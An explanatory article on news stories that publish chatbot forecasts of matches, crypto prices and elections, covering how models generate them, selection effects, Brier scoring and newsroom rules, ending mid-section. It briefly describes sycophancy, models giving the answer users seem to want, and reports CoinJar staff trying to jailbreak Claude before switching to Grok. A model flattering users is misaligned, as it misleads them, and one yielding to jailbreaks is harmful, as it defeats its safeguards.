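# News stories built on chatbot predictions, and how they feed back into AI systems

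## What chatbot prediction stories are

In a chatbot prediction story, a journalist asks a chatbot what will happen in a match, a market or an election, and publishes the answer as the news. A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, that answers typed questions in prose. Outlets have run such stories since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In a typical example from the 2026 football World Cup, sports writers at USA Today asked Copilot on Monday 15 June to predict the day's four matches. Copilot picked a winner for each, but all four ended in draws, as Wilkins reported in *Sports Journalists Asked Microsoft's Copilot to Predict World Cup Matches* (2026).

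| Match | Copilot's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spain v Cape Verde | 3–0 | 0–0 |
| Belgium v Egypt | 2–1 | 1–1 |
| Uruguay v Saudi Arabia | 2–1 | 1–1 |
| Iran v New Zealand | 1–0 | 2–2 |

Copilot also gave reasons for the scores. According to its answer, Spain would take so many shots that the Cape Verde defence would eventually give way. Wilkins suspected that this came more from media hype Copilot had taken in than from any analysis. That is a guess, since the article doesn't identify which pages, if any, the answer drew on.

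### The parts of the story, and its neighbours

A chatbot prediction story combines a question about the future, a named chatbot, a quoted answer, and a headline that presents the chatbot as the forecaster. *ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity predict the 2026 World Cup winner* (Jones, 2026) has all four. The headline on the page begins "I asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity", but a shorter title, which the page's code supplies for some link previews, leaves out "I asked" and so doesn't mention the journalist.

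A chatbot prediction story contains a chatbot-attributed forecast, which is a published statement about the future whose stated source is a chatbot's answer. The definition depends on the source the article gives, so it includes some borderline cases. In November 2025, BBC Sport's *Sutton's predictions v rapper Kofi Stone* printed a line marked "AI's prediction" under the tips of the pundit Chris Sutton and a guest. A note identified the chatbot as Copilot and gave the question it was asked. These forecasts count even though the headline doesn't mention AI.

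Several other kinds of forecast look similar in a headline. A statistical model is a set of equations fitted to past results. *Machine learning gives the U.S. a 1% chance of winning* (Zeileis, 2026) presents a forecast from such a model for the same World Cup, and the number in the title is a probability. Squawka (2026) ran an "AI predictor" for the same matches that USA Today asked Copilot about, but it too was a model built on match data and bookmakers' odds, not a chatbot. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. Engineers also build AI systems specifically to forecast. Many use the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but they typically search for evidence, combine many attempts at the question and keep a scored record of their forecasts, steps that journalists usually skip when they ask a chatbot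 for a prediction.

### Machines as forecasters before chatbots

Newsrooms were presenting machines as forecasters seventy years before ChatGPT. On election night in November 1952, the American network CBS introduced viewers to UNIVAC, a computer made by Remington Rand. The newsman Charles Collingwood sat at a mock-up console in New York, while the real machine ran in Philadelphia, and asked on air, "Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?" When no answer came, he and the anchor, Walter Cronkite, filled the silence with banter (Bochannek, 2012, *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?*).

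UNIVAC had in fact produced a forecast. According to IEEE-USA, it compared early returns with the votes the programmers expected in the same places based on past elections, then applied the difference to places that had yet to report. With just over 3 million votes in, it gave odds of 100 to 1 on Dwight Eisenhower, in a race that had looked close. The printout described in the Computer History Museum's *UNIVAC predicts the election results* reads "00 to 1" because the programmers hadn't expected to need three digits. Somebody then held the forecast back. The public radio station WRVO (2012) says it was most likely the programmers, while Bochannek leaves open whether it was Remington Rand or CBS. After midnight, Remington Rand's representative, Art Draper, went on air and conceded that the machine had been right.

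People usually tell this as a story about humans who should have trusted a computer. The journalism scholar Ira Chinoy, in an interview with the University of Maryland, called that a "cartoon-like version". According to the Computer History Museum's *Election Night 1952* (2024), a Remington Rand publicity campaign did much to spread the story, and NBC had a rival computer, the Monrobot, on air the same night. In his dissertation, *Battle of the Brains*, Chinoy argues that the network used the computer more to capture attention than to change election reporting, and that the machine lent prestige to whoever used it. If he is right, the computer was already part of the attraction in 1952, however good its forecast was.

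In Britain, machine forecasts became a regular football story under the name "supercomputer". *Another "super computer" has predicted the final Premier League table* (Redmond, 2017) reported a radio station's forecast that Arsenal would finish sixth, in a tone already weary of such stories. The word normally means one of the world's fastest computers, but in football it tends to mean an ordinary statistical model.

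In January 2016 SAM, the Sports Analytics Machine, joined the BBC's weekly contest against the pundit Mark Lawrenson. University of Salford's *SAM knows the score* (2016) explains that statisticians estimated each team's attack and defence strengths from past results, allowed for home advantage (home teams score about 1.2 times as many goals) and calculated a probability for every possible scoreline. McHale, who co-created SAM, described it in *The Science behind the Sports Analytics Machine* as a name for "a whole load of data, algorithms, equations and statistical models". A press office later called it a supercomputer, in University of Liverpool's *Real Madrid most likely Champions League winners, according to football supercomputer* (2018), but economists with a similar model at the University of Reading (2019) put "super-computer" in quotation marks.

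The best-known current example belongs to the sports data company Opta. Stats Perform's *Enhance Your In-Game Coverage and Digital Engagement With Opta Predictions*, a sales page from Opta's owner, says the world of sport calls Opta's prediction models the "Opta Supercomputer". These models simulate a match or a season tens of thousands of times and count how often each outcome occurs. The output is a percentage, which headlines often convey poorly. Before the 2025 Europa League final, Football365's *Man Utd and Spurs so stupid they've broken the supercomputers* collected rival stories in which one outlet had Tottenham winning 50.3% of 10,000 simulations and another had Manchester United winning 50.7%. The article compared the exercise to a supercomputer predicting a coin toss.

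Machine forecasting came close to its present form in 2014, when Microsoft had Cortana, the voice assistant on its phones, announce the predicted winners of World Cup matches and then American football matches. The predictions came from the company's search engine, Bing, according to Microsoft's *Cortana now predicts outcomes of NFL match-ups* (2014). A program with a name and a voice now delivered the forecasts, but a system made for forecasting still produced them.

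### What changed when a reporter could simply ask

SAM's makers had worked on it for three years by the time its predictions were compared with Lawrenson's. The BBC's column in November 2025 used a one-line Copilot prompt, "predict this weekend's Premier League scores". SAM had calculated a probability for each result, but BBC Sport published Copilot's predicted scores without probabilities.

A reporter can now get a forecast from a chatbot for almost nothing, without data or anyone who understands forecasting. Unlike a football model, which can forecast only football, a chatbot will answer whatever the reporter types, which is how the genre spread to prices and politics. It also gives its answer in fluent sentences, with reasons, that the reporter can quote. Sandle (2026), in *Can chatbots predict election results?*, worries less about whether chatbots' election forecasts are accurate than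 about whether AI can influence the vote.

Chatbot predictions are also harder to check. McHale could list the data that went into SAM and test the model against the betting market, but a reporter who types a question into a chatbot doesn't know what information produced the answer and can't rerun the same calculation.

Some news stories compare the predictions of several chatbots. Digi.no's *Kunstig intelligens påvirker årets VM og spår vinnerne*, a Norwegian news agency report from June 2026, lists the chatbots' picks for the World Cup winner. ChatGPT and Claude picked Spain, the French company Mistral's Le Chat picked France, and the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek and Qwen picked Argentina. One pick from each chatbot is too little to show that Le Chat chose France because of its French origin, since the same chatbot can give a different answer the next time.

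### How a chatbot produces a forecast

A chatbot runs on a language model. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, the training corpus, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. They then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing them. When a user sends a prompt (the question, plus any role or facts the user supplies), the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model calculates again with the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

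The software usually picks the next word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose that after the words "The winner will be" a model gives "Spain" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.3. If ten reporters ask the same question, about six will get Spain and about three will get France. Each could accurately report what the chatbot predicted, but their articles would disagree. The answer can also shift when the company changes the model or the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt.

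The 0.6 in that example is the probability that the word "Spain" comes next, not Spain's chance of winning. If nearly every preview picks the same favourite, a model may give that team's name a probability of 0.95 even though the team has perhaps a 15% chance of winning the tournament. A reporter who wants an estimate of that chance has to ask for one, and the answer is also generated text, which may or may not be a good estimate.

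Many current chatbots generate lengthy working before they answer, and this working can affect the forecast. But when a chatbot gives the score first and explains it afterwards, it generates the explanation as a continuation of text that already contains the score. The explanation may be a sensible case for a 3–0 win without being what led the chatbot to predict one.

A model is trained only on text written before a certain date, called the training cutoff. This matters for forecasts because team news and polls go out of date quickly. In USA Today's *NFL playoff predictions by Microsoft Copilot AI for every game* (2026), Copilot picked Bo Nix of the Denver Broncos as the most valuable player of the coming Super Bowl, but only after the reporter reminded it that Russell Wilson no longer played for Denver. The mistake probably came from old training text, and the correction means that the published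 pick was partly the reporter's work.

Chatbots get around their training cutoff by retrieval: they fetch web pages and add the text to the prompt before the model answers. This can fail. In January 2026, according to BBC Sport's *Sutton's predictions v Tony McGuinness of Above and Beyond*, Copilot first replied that there were no Premier League matches on the days in question, and the BBC had to type in each fixture by name. When retrieval works, it brings in injuries and betting odds, and sometimes other people's predictions. After losing a week to Copilot, Sutton joked to BBC Sport, "It's either copying me, or someone must be telling it what to do." Nobody has shown that Copilot used his column, but a chatbot with web search could.

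Sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer that the user seems to want or believe, also influences the answer. It arises at least partly because models are trained on ratings from people, who tend to prefer answers that agree with them. For example, a supporter who asks a chatbot why Norway will win reveals which forecast they would welcome.

### Winners, probabilities and the Brier score

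Copilot's four scores were point forecasts, which give a single value or winner with no probability attached and so hide how close the call was. Footy Stat Machine's online *Premier League predictions* for early December 2026 include both point forecasts and probabilities. The site's model gave Coventry City a 39% chance of beating Ipswich Town, with 25% for a draw and 36% for an Ipswich win, and predicted a 2–1 Coventry win. Across the ten matches of that round, the model put the chance of a draw at between 19% and 27%, which adds up to more than two expected draws. None of the ten predicted scores was a draw, because a draw was not the most likely result in any single match.

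Almost any forecaster who names the most likely result would have done badly on Monday 15 June, when four World Cup matches ended in draws. GoalIQ's *Free FPL Tools* reports the record of another football model, which correctly predicted 224 of 442 completed matches but none of the 120 draws. About 27% of those matches were draws. If the four World Cup matches were independent and each had that chance of a draw, all four would be drawn about once in 180 such days.

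Not everyone missed. The human-written preview in Sports Mole's *Monday's World Cup predictions and previews including Spain vs. Cape Verde* (2026) predicted a 1–1 draw between Belgium and Egypt. Copilot has also predicted draws, in two of the ten matches in the BBC's November column. Copilot's longer record is a better guide to its skill than one unlucky day.

Probabilities allow a fairer test. A forecaster has good calibration if stated probabilities agree with how often the events happen, so that about 70 of every 100 events given a 70% chance take place. No single match can show whether a forecaster is calibrated. The usual measure of a set of forecasts is the Brier score, which for one forecast is

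(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The scores are averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The same forecast for an event that doesn't happen scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Answering 0.5 to everything earns 0.25 every time.

Forecasters get the best expected score under this formula by stating their honest probabilities. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect an average score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and lower scores are better. The first term is zero only when p equals q, and the second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. With a true chance of 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, while claiming certainty gives 0.20. A point forecast such as "Spain will win" gives no p,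 so scoring it this way requires treating it as a probability of 1. Copilot's four picks then score 1 each, the worst possible score. That may be harsher than Copilot deserves, since nobody printed what probabilities it would have given.

### From the prompt to the article and back

Once published, a forecast attributed to a chatbot is ordinary web text, and other articles are often the first to repeat it. News Central TV's *AI Predicts World Cup Winner* (2026) repeated the picks of Spain that Tom's Guide, the site that ran Jones's story, had obtained from three chatbots, together with results from another outlet and from analysts at Bank of America. This made the answers to a few typed questions look like broad agreement among machines.

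From there the forecast can get back to a chatbot in two ways. The faster one is web search. A search engine indexes the article, and when a user asks a chatbot who will win, the chatbot may retrieve the article and use it to write its reply. This can happen before the match is played. The forecast now comes from a news outlet, and the model may give it more weight than a chatbot's guess deserves, or fail to recognize it as a forecast. AI systems sometimes report future events as if they had already happened. PYMNTS's *An AI Told Millions Norway Won. The Match Hadn't Started* (2026) describes an AI product from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that reported a 3–2 Norwegian win over Brazil before kick-off. That error alone is not evidence that the score came from a prediction story.

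The slow way is through training, when developers gather web pages for a later model's corpus and the article may be among them. By then the match is usually long over, so the corpus may also include reports of the real result and a few pieces mocking the difference. Researchers call it data contamination when training or retrieved text distorts what a model learns or what a test of the model measures. An old forecast could do either. A model might learn from it how confident a prediction should sound, and a researcher who later asked the model to "forecast" the same match could be testing its memory rather than its ability to predict.

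## How a chatbot's answer becomes a news story

Someone has to publish a forecast before it can reach a chatbot again, and a reporter makes several choices between receiving the chatbot's reply and finishing the story. Nobody appears to have published a content analysis of these stories, which would count what each story in a large sample contains. The examples below therefore show some of what outlets do, but not how often they do it. The prices in them don't indicate what any asset is worth.

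### Choosing a topic and wording the question

A good topic has a date when the answer will be known and an audience that already cares. CryptoPotato's *What is Ripple's (XRP) Most Likely Price for New Year's Eve?* (2025) explains that the site asked four chatbots for a prediction because XRP, a cryptocurrency closely linked to the payments company Ripple, has "a huge army of dedicated holders" and predictions about it always attract interest.

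Sometimes a site questions a chatbot because the chatbot is already in the news. In January 2025, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek unsettled the markets because its developer seemed to have matched American rivals at a fraction of the cost. For *DeepSeek AI predicts XRP price for end of 2025* (2025), Finbold asked DeepSeek about XRP on the grounds that the chatbot was a main, if "vicarious", cause of the latest fall in XRP's price.

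AI companies also supply topics for news stories. China Daily's *World Cup predictions become new battleground for AI* (2026) reports that the developers of Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax all launched prediction features during the 2026 World Cup. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, offered users who picked winners a share of a trillion tokens. Guo Tao, an AI specialist, told the newspaper that the tournament gave such companies a rare chance to show their models to a wider audience.

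A chatbot's answer can become a news story even if it contains no forecast. In October 2024 the American magazine Newsweek asked ChatGPT who would win the presidential election, and ChatGPT replied that the race was too close to predict with certainty. Asia Business Daily's *Will Trump Win the US Presidential Election?* reported that reply to readers in South Korea.

Next, somebody has to write the prompt. Before the same election, NDTV's *Who Will Win US Election 2024?* (2024) reported that ChatGPT had "adopted the role of 'AI Nostradamus'" and predicted in rhyme that neither Donald Trump nor Kamala Harris would take power. Somebody had almost certainly asked for a prophecy in the style of the sixteenth-century astrologer, though NDTV's phrasing makes it sound as if the chatbot chose the role itself.

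A missing prompt matters just as much when the answer looks sober. In *China's DeepSeek AI Predicts the Price of XRP, Pepe and Shiba Inu*, an August story for the site Cryptonews, Hakki (2025) presented three coins that, according to DeepSeek, could bring the most impressive returns. Without the prompt, readers can't tell whether DeepSeek chose the coins from the whole market or Hakki named them and asked how high they could go. The second possibility would make the same answer much less interesting.

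### How many times to ask, and which answer to print

Since a chatbot's answers vary, a reporter also decides, knowingly or not, how many to collect. At about the time Finbold asked DeepSeek about XRP, Finance Magnates, a trade publication for the retail trading industry, reported a DeepSeek forecast of $3.50 to $5.00 for the same coin and date. The answer Finbold received, as GOBankingRates' *AI Predicts This Crypto To Reach $10 in 2025* (2025) later quoted it, gave $8.50 as "the most plausible price target". Different prompts or chance could explain the gap.

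Chatbots' answers also change over time. *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) describes a project in which researchers put more than 12,000 election questions to 12 models and collected over 16 million responses. The responses shifted markedly as companies updated the models and as the campaign moved on, so one reply from one afternoon is a very small sample.

A reporter who asks repeatedly then has to pick, and picking can change the forecast a good deal even when every quotation is genuine. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a chatbot's answers about the year-end price of Bitcoin have a mean of $100,000 and a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of $15,000, and that they roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If a reporter asks n times, in separate conversations, and prints the highest answer, the expected published figure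 is

mean + cₙ × standard deviation

where cₙ is the expected highest of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To find it, note that the chance of all n draws falling below some value x is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that one draw does. That gives the distribution of the highest draw, and its average is cₙ. For five draws it is about 1.163 and for fifteen about 1.736, so:

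- 5 runs: $100,000 + 1.163 × $15,000 ≈ $117,400
- 15 runs: $100,000 + 1.736 × $15,000 ≈ $126,000

A single run would produce an answer above $117,400 about one time in eight, and above $126,000 about one time in 24. A reporter writing a pessimistic story could print the lowest of five answers and expect about $82,600. Printing the average of all fifteen would remove the effect of picking an extreme answer, and that average would typically differ from $100,000 by about $3,900.

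Real answers probably don't follow a neat bell curve, since chatbots like round numbers. The problem also doesn't need a scheming reporter. If fifteen reporters each ask once and a sixteenth writes up the most striking result, the expected figure is the same $126,000. (Asking fifteen different chatbots, as one Bitcoin story did, is a slightly different case, because each may have its own typical answer.)

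None of the stories here shows a reporter discarding lower numbers, but readers couldn't tell if one had. Selection within a single answer is visible in print. DeepSeek gave Finance Magnates three scenarios for Bitcoin in 2025: a base case of $100,000 to $150,000, a bullish case of $350,000, and a "black swan" case, meaning a rare and unforeseen event, with a peak of $500,000. The headline used the $500,000 figure, which is four times the middle of the base case. That is a far bigger increase than one could expect from running the prompt fifteen times in the illustration above.

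Averaging can also hide choices and conditions behind the figures. In early 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange CoinJar asked several chatbots for XRP's price at the end of the year. Claude refused, even after staff tried to "jailbreak" it (get round its restrictions with specially written prompts), so they asked Grok instead. CoinJar's *XRP Price Predictions* then averaged $5 from Gemini, $10 from ChatGPT, $3.35 from Copilot and $10 from Grok to get $7.09. Without Grok's figure, the average would have been $6.12. The average also left out the conditions attached to three of the four figures. Gemini, for instance, had said XRP could reach $5 or higher if American regulation became clear and banks adopted it.

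### Commentary and headlines

A number alone makes a short article, so reporters add explanation, which can be wrong whether or not the forecast is. About a week before the end of 2025, Daodu's *AI Price Forecasts for Bitcoin, Ethereum, Solana, and XRP in 2025* (2025) compared three chatbots' price forecasts for 31 December. Daodu called ChatGPT the "most bullish across the board" and linked this to a positive bias in its training data, but DeepSeek's forecasts were higher for three of the four coins.

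Daodu also wrote that all three chatbots expected only narrow price swings. Yet their forecasts for Solana, then trading at about $122, were $185, $195 and $200, a rise of more than 50% in eight days. The chatbots may have been using an out-of-date Solana price. The article doesn't show whether they were, because Daodu treated the forecasts as opinions and read each one as a sign of the chatbot's personality.

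GOBankingRates, a personal finance site, reported a DeepSeek forecast for XRP with a base case of $6 to $8 and a "most plausible" price of $8.50, which is outside that range. Even the bearish case, $4 to $5, was at least double the $1.98 that XRP had touched on 28 February. The site printed all these figures without comment. It also described the tariff-driven price falls of February and wrote that DeepSeek had noted some of these concerns, although Finbold had put its question to DeepSeek in January.

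The headline is usually the last step, and it adds the most authority to a chatbot's answer. In its original headline, Finbold reported only that DeepSeek had predicted a price. When GOBankingRates retold the story, it changed "DeepSeek AI" to "AI", presented the best-case price of $10 as the forecast, and ended the headline with "Should You Buy It?" The page also carries the site's standard "Reviewed by Experts" badge.

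Finance Magnates introduced DeepSeek, a general-purpose chatbot, as "a predictive analytics platform" that used machine learning, sentiment analysis and economic data. This makes it sound like a product built for forecasting markets. The outlet repeated the description and the $500,000 figure in a later article, *XRP Awaits Direction; Ripple CEO Garlinghouse Sees Bitcoin Hitting $200K*.

In December 2025, a Sports Illustrated site published *AI computer model predicts surprising result in Bills-Patriots AFC East showdown* (Whitt, 2025), about an American football match between the Buffalo Bills and the New England Patriots. The "AI computer model" was Copilot, as stated in the line below the headline. Copilot predicted that New England would win by three points, though bookmakers had Buffalo as slight favourites. A language model is technically a computer model, but football readers know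 the phrase from purpose-built match simulations.

| Story | The chatbot's answer | Headline or section heading |
|---|---|---|
| GOBankingRates, 2025 | $8.50 most plausible, $10 if all goes well | "AI Predicts This Crypto To Reach $10 in 2025" |
| Finance Magnates, 2025 | Base case $100,000–150,000, extreme case $500,000 | "DeepSeek AI Predicts Bitcoin at $500K in 2025" |
| Whitt, 2025 | New England to win 27–24 | "AI computer model predicts surprising result" |
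| NDTV, 2024 | A rhyming prophecy of an unnamed "dark horse" | "AI Makes Stunning Predictions" |

Retelling a story doesn't always give it more authority. When the Bangladeshi newspaper Dhaka Tribune picked up the Nostradamus verses from NDTV on 5 November 2024, its editors toned down "stunning" to "bizarre" (*US Election 2024*, 2024).

### Advertising and syndication

Many of the cryptocurrency examples promote a product or service. CryptoPotato's article ends with a link offering readers $1,500 in rewards for registering with an exchange. In Daodu's article, the bullet points that summarise the forecasts include a line about opening a cryptocurrency account with the finance company SoFi. The article also has a notice that the publisher may earn money from sponsors' links and from affiliate links, which pay the publisher when a reader signs up or buys something. CoinJar is an exchange, so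 its whole page is in a sense an advertisement.

Hakki's story also promotes a coin for which DeepSeek made no forecast. After giving DeepSeek's forecasts for three established coins, it turns to TOKEN6900, which was still in presale, meaning that its makers were selling it before it traded on exchanges. The section heading includes the phrase "Potential for 1000x Gains", and the article ends with a link for taking part in the sale. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Predicts the Price of XRP, XMR, and ADA* (2025) also turns to a presale coin, and makes the lack of a forecast a selling point by describing the coin as "flying under ChatGPT's radar".

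Cryptonewz's *China's DeepSeek AI Predicts the Price of XRP, Solana, Pi Coin* opens with a disclosure that the site may earn commission but that this never influences its content. Two sentences into the article itself, it says that DeepSeek "believes" the three coins are "the best buys around". It would be hard to show that commission shaped any of these forecasts, but a publisher that earns money when readers open trading accounts has a reason to prefer the answer in which prices go up. The selection arithmetic shows that acting on that preference would take little effort.

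Finally, other sites copy the story. The data site CryptoRank republished Hakki's whole article, including the presale link. Rewriting a story, as GOBankingRates did, at least gives a careful editor a chance to catch a mistake, but a straight repost repeats the forecast, the commentary and the advertisement. A reader who arrives from a search engine may see only that several sites report the same prediction.

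### What the reader doesn't learn

A reader would need seven pieces of information to judge one of these forecasts, and the reporters mostly left them out. The table includes the partial exceptions because they show that reporters can provide this information.

| Missing item | Why it matters | Partial exception |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | The question may have asked for a bold or optimistic answer | BBC Sport printed its one-line Copilot prompt |
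| Model version | One product name covers models of very different ability | None found |
| Date of the question | An answer can predate important news | Daodu gave the number of days left to the deadline |
| Number of runs | One answer may be untypical | None found |
| Discarded answers | The printed one may be the most dramatic | CoinJar reported Claude's refusal |
| Probability | A coin toss and a near-certainty look alike | Finance Magnates gave 70% for Ripple winning a court case, but nothing for the prices |
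| Earlier record | It is the only direct evidence of skill | Whitt gave Copilot's season record |

Whitt's figures deserve some credit. Copilot had picked 138 winners and 70 losers that season, with one tie, a success rate of 66%. But the article doesn't compare this rate with anything, such as how often the bookmakers' favourite had won. CoinJar's staff said they had also asked a chatbot for prices the year before, but didn't say how those forecasts had turned out.

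### What newsroom rules require

Most newsroom rules on AI cover reporters who use a chatbot to research, write or edit. The rules don't fit prediction stories well, because in those the reporter writes the story and uses the chatbot in place of an interviewee.

The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, set an early standard in August 2023 when it told staff to treat anything from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material", subject to its usual sourcing standards, and not to use ChatGPT to create publishable content. Axios' *Newsrooms grapple with rules for AI* (2023) reported that AP did allow clearly labelled AI images when they were themselves the subject of a story. By analogy, an editor might defend printing a chatbot's forecast if the story really is about the chatbot.

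AP loosened its rules on AI in July 2026. Its journalists may now use AI for early research, translation, summaries and help with headlines, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), but a journalist must review all output, and AI can't replace source verification. The Guardian revised its rules in March 2026, The Conversation reported, and permits limited uses with human oversight and a senior editor's explicit permission. Poynter, an American journalism institute, wrote its *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) for other newsrooms to adapt. Under the template, journalists "strive to verify" any AI-generated material that readers see.

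Review and verification are good safeguards against invented facts, but not against bad forecasts. Reading a forecast before quoting it doesn't show whether it is right, and there is no fact to check it against until the event takes place. Before then, a reporter can verify only that the chatbot gave that answer and how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

Rules about presentation apply more readily. In Britain, clause 1 of the code from the Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026) covers inaccurate and misleading information, including headlines that the text doesn't support. The regulator IPSO enforces the code whatever tools a publisher has used. In *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, an article for IPSO, Steigenberger adds that the clause covers misleading attribution and that publishers should clearly distinguish comment, conjecture and fact. GOBankingRates is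 an American site that IPSO doesn't regulate. But if a British newspaper that belongs to IPSO ran the same headline over the same text, a reader could reasonably complain that "To Reach $10" presents the best case as the prediction.

Impress, a smaller British regulator, organised its guidance, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), under the existing clauses of its code, including those on accuracy, attribution, sources and transparency. In the United States, the Society of Professional Journalists has been revising its ethics code, and Pew Research Center's *The Briefing* quoted a new line, "speed, technology or medium do not excuse inaccuracy or unfairness". That code is voluntary, as are Poynter-style newsroom policies, and a cryptocurrency site funded by affiliate links may have adopted none of them.

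### Should a chatbot be a source at all?

In TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots aren't the problem*, the technology journalist Lance Ulanoff argued that chatbots are recreational tools and "cannot be trusted as sources". Ulanoff wrote the piece in 2023, after a German magazine ran an AI-generated "interview" with the racing driver Michael Schumacher. Ulanoff expected that another journalist, not necessarily a bad one, would one day find a careless re-report of the invented quotes and repeat them as fact.

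*AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list kept by the trade magazine Press Gazette, includes a similar case. A New York Times story attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre words that came from an AI-generated summary of his views. Chatbot prediction stories are better in one respect, because they name the chatbot. But they resemble the Times story in what happens afterwards, when the number spreads more widely than the details of how it was produced.

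Stephen Adler, who directs an ethics and journalism programme at New York University, takes the other side in CJR's *How Journalists Can Make AI Work for Them* (2026). Adler compares a chatbot to an erratic but useful human source and wouldn't ignore it. The article discloses that OpenAI gave the programme seed money in 2023. Adler says a reporter shouldn't rely on a chatbot as the only source, must check its facts, and should tell the audience as far as possible how both the reporter and the chatbot got the information. Adler accepts that nobody can hold a chatbot to account for its mistakes. ChatGPT's critique of a draft of the article included the false claim that there was no Pope Leo XIV.

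Most of the examples fail those conditions. Several have no source for the forecast except a chatbot. Asking four chatbots helps less than asking four analysts would, since the models are trained on much the same public text and may be retrieving the same web pages. Copilot's answer to CoinJar attributed its $3.35 forecast to "recent internet sentiment and various analyst predictions". If that account is accurate, at least one of the four forecasts in that average was partly based on other people's forecasts.

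Publishers have two better defences than Adler's, since neither depends on the chatbot being reliable. One is that the stories are entertainment and everybody knows it. CoinJar's staff wrote that they were asking "for a lark", warned that chatbots make things up, and added that XRP could go to zero. That tone is hard to object to, as is a rhyming Nostradamus. But the joke protects readers only if it is repeated along with the prediction. A wrong football score loses most readers no money, but the joke is harder to defend on the website of a company that sells the coin, or above a bonus for opening a trading account.

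The other defence is that these stories test the tools in public. Daodu called the December comparison a "real-time accuracy test" and promised to publish the errors, along with a comparison with human analysts, on 1 January 2026. China Daily's article reported a miss by the major models, which had favoured Brazil against Morocco in a match that ended 1–1. This is the stronger argument, since forecasts published before the event can't be quietly revised. But it only works if the outlet decides in advance how to score the forecasts and then reports the score whatever it is. An outlet that revisits only its correct forecasts repeats the selection problem at the level of whole articles.

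### A story that readers could check

Opinion pollsters have faced a similar problem for decades, because a poll's result also depends on how the question is worded and who answers it. Their professional codes rely on disclosure. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) submitted a revised code to its members with new and expanded disclosure requirements, partly in response to the growing use of AI in research.

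A prediction story could carry the same sort of note. For the invented Bitcoin example, the reporter might explain that they asked a named version of the chatbot the same question 16 times on 2 December, in new conversations with web search switched on, and got 15 answers and one refusal. The note would include the full prompt and, instead of a single figure, the median of the 15 answers (about $100,000) and their range (say, $74,000 to $126,000). The reporter would also ask the chatbot for the probability that the price would finish above a stated level, so that readers could score the forecast later, and would print last year's forecast beside last year's price. Finally, the reporter would link to the complete replies, so that anyone could see what the article left out, and disclose who earns what from the links on the page.

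Such a note would stop a reporter from passing off a lucky or extreme answer as the typical one, though it wouldn't make the chatbot any better at forecasting. A weekend football column doesn't need all of that detail, and the BBC's practice of naming the chatbot and printing the question is probably enough there. An article that asks "Should You Buy It?" has more reason to include the full note.

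## How the wording of the question changes the forecast

In February 2025, Bitcoin.com News asked fifteen chatbots where bitcoin's price would stand at the end of the year, and it published the prompt it used. The prompt gave the current price, $96,000, and the recent peak, $109,356. It told each chatbot to answer as a "sage crypto analyst" and to name one closing price. The article's text includes nine of the answers, all above the current price. The lowest was $100,000, and the highest was a range of $150,000 to $200,000.

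They were also all too high. Bitcoin trades round the clock and has no official closing price, but Bloomingbit reported a price of $87,646 on the Coinbase exchange at 5 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2025. The Daily Upside's *Investors Trim Their New Year's Resolutions for Bitcoin After Its Bumpy Year* also put the price below $88,000 that day.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Too high by |
|---|---|
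| $96,000 (the current price in the prompt) | $8,354, or 10% |
| $100,000 (the lowest answer) | $12,354, or 14% |
| $109,356 (the peak in the prompt) | $21,710, or 25% |
| $150,000 (bottom of the highest answer) | $62,354, or 71% |
| $200,000 (top of the highest answer) | $112,354, or 128% |

Repeating the current price given in the prompt would have been more accurate than all nine. That doesn't prove that chatbots are always too optimistic about bitcoin, since one year gives only one outcome and chatbots trained on similar text tend to miss in the same direction. The price had been above $126,000 in October, according to The Daily Upside, so a forecast of $100,000 for that month would have been too low.

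The story also can't show which part of the prompt, if any, made the answers optimistic. The mention of the peak or the role of crypto analyst might have raised the forecasts, or the chatbots might have given the same answers to a plain question. To find out, the site needed a control prompt, the same question without the feature being tested.

A reporter could test three features at once by writing eight versions of the prompt, with and without the peak, with and without the role, and asking either for one price or for a range. Five runs of each version make 40 answers, and every feature then divides them into 20 with it and 20 without. If answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of $15,000, as in the earlier invented example, the difference between two averages of 20 has a standard error of

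$15,000 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ $4,700

so a feature would have to move the average by roughly $9,500 to stand out clearly from chance. That is an afternoon's work for one chatbot.

Even asking for a single price could raise the answer a little, because the question doesn't specify whether to give the median or the mean. Bitcoin can triple but can't fall by more than 100%, so its possible prices stretch further above the median than below it, which pulls the mean up. Suppose a forecaster thinks bitcoin is as likely to finish above $96,000 as below it, with about two chances in three of finishing between $60,000 and $154,000. If the logarithm of the price follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation is 0.47 and the mean price is $96,000 × e^(0.47²/2), or about $107,000. A forecaster with no opinion on whether bitcoin will rise or fall could honestly give either figure. This might explain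 the lowest of the nine answers, but it can hardly explain answers of $150,000 or more.

### Asking for a story instead of a prediction

Researchers have run the kind of comparison that the bitcoin story lacked, and their experiments show which kinds of wording changed the forecasts. Most of the models they tested date from 2023 to 2025, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the chatbots reporters use today.

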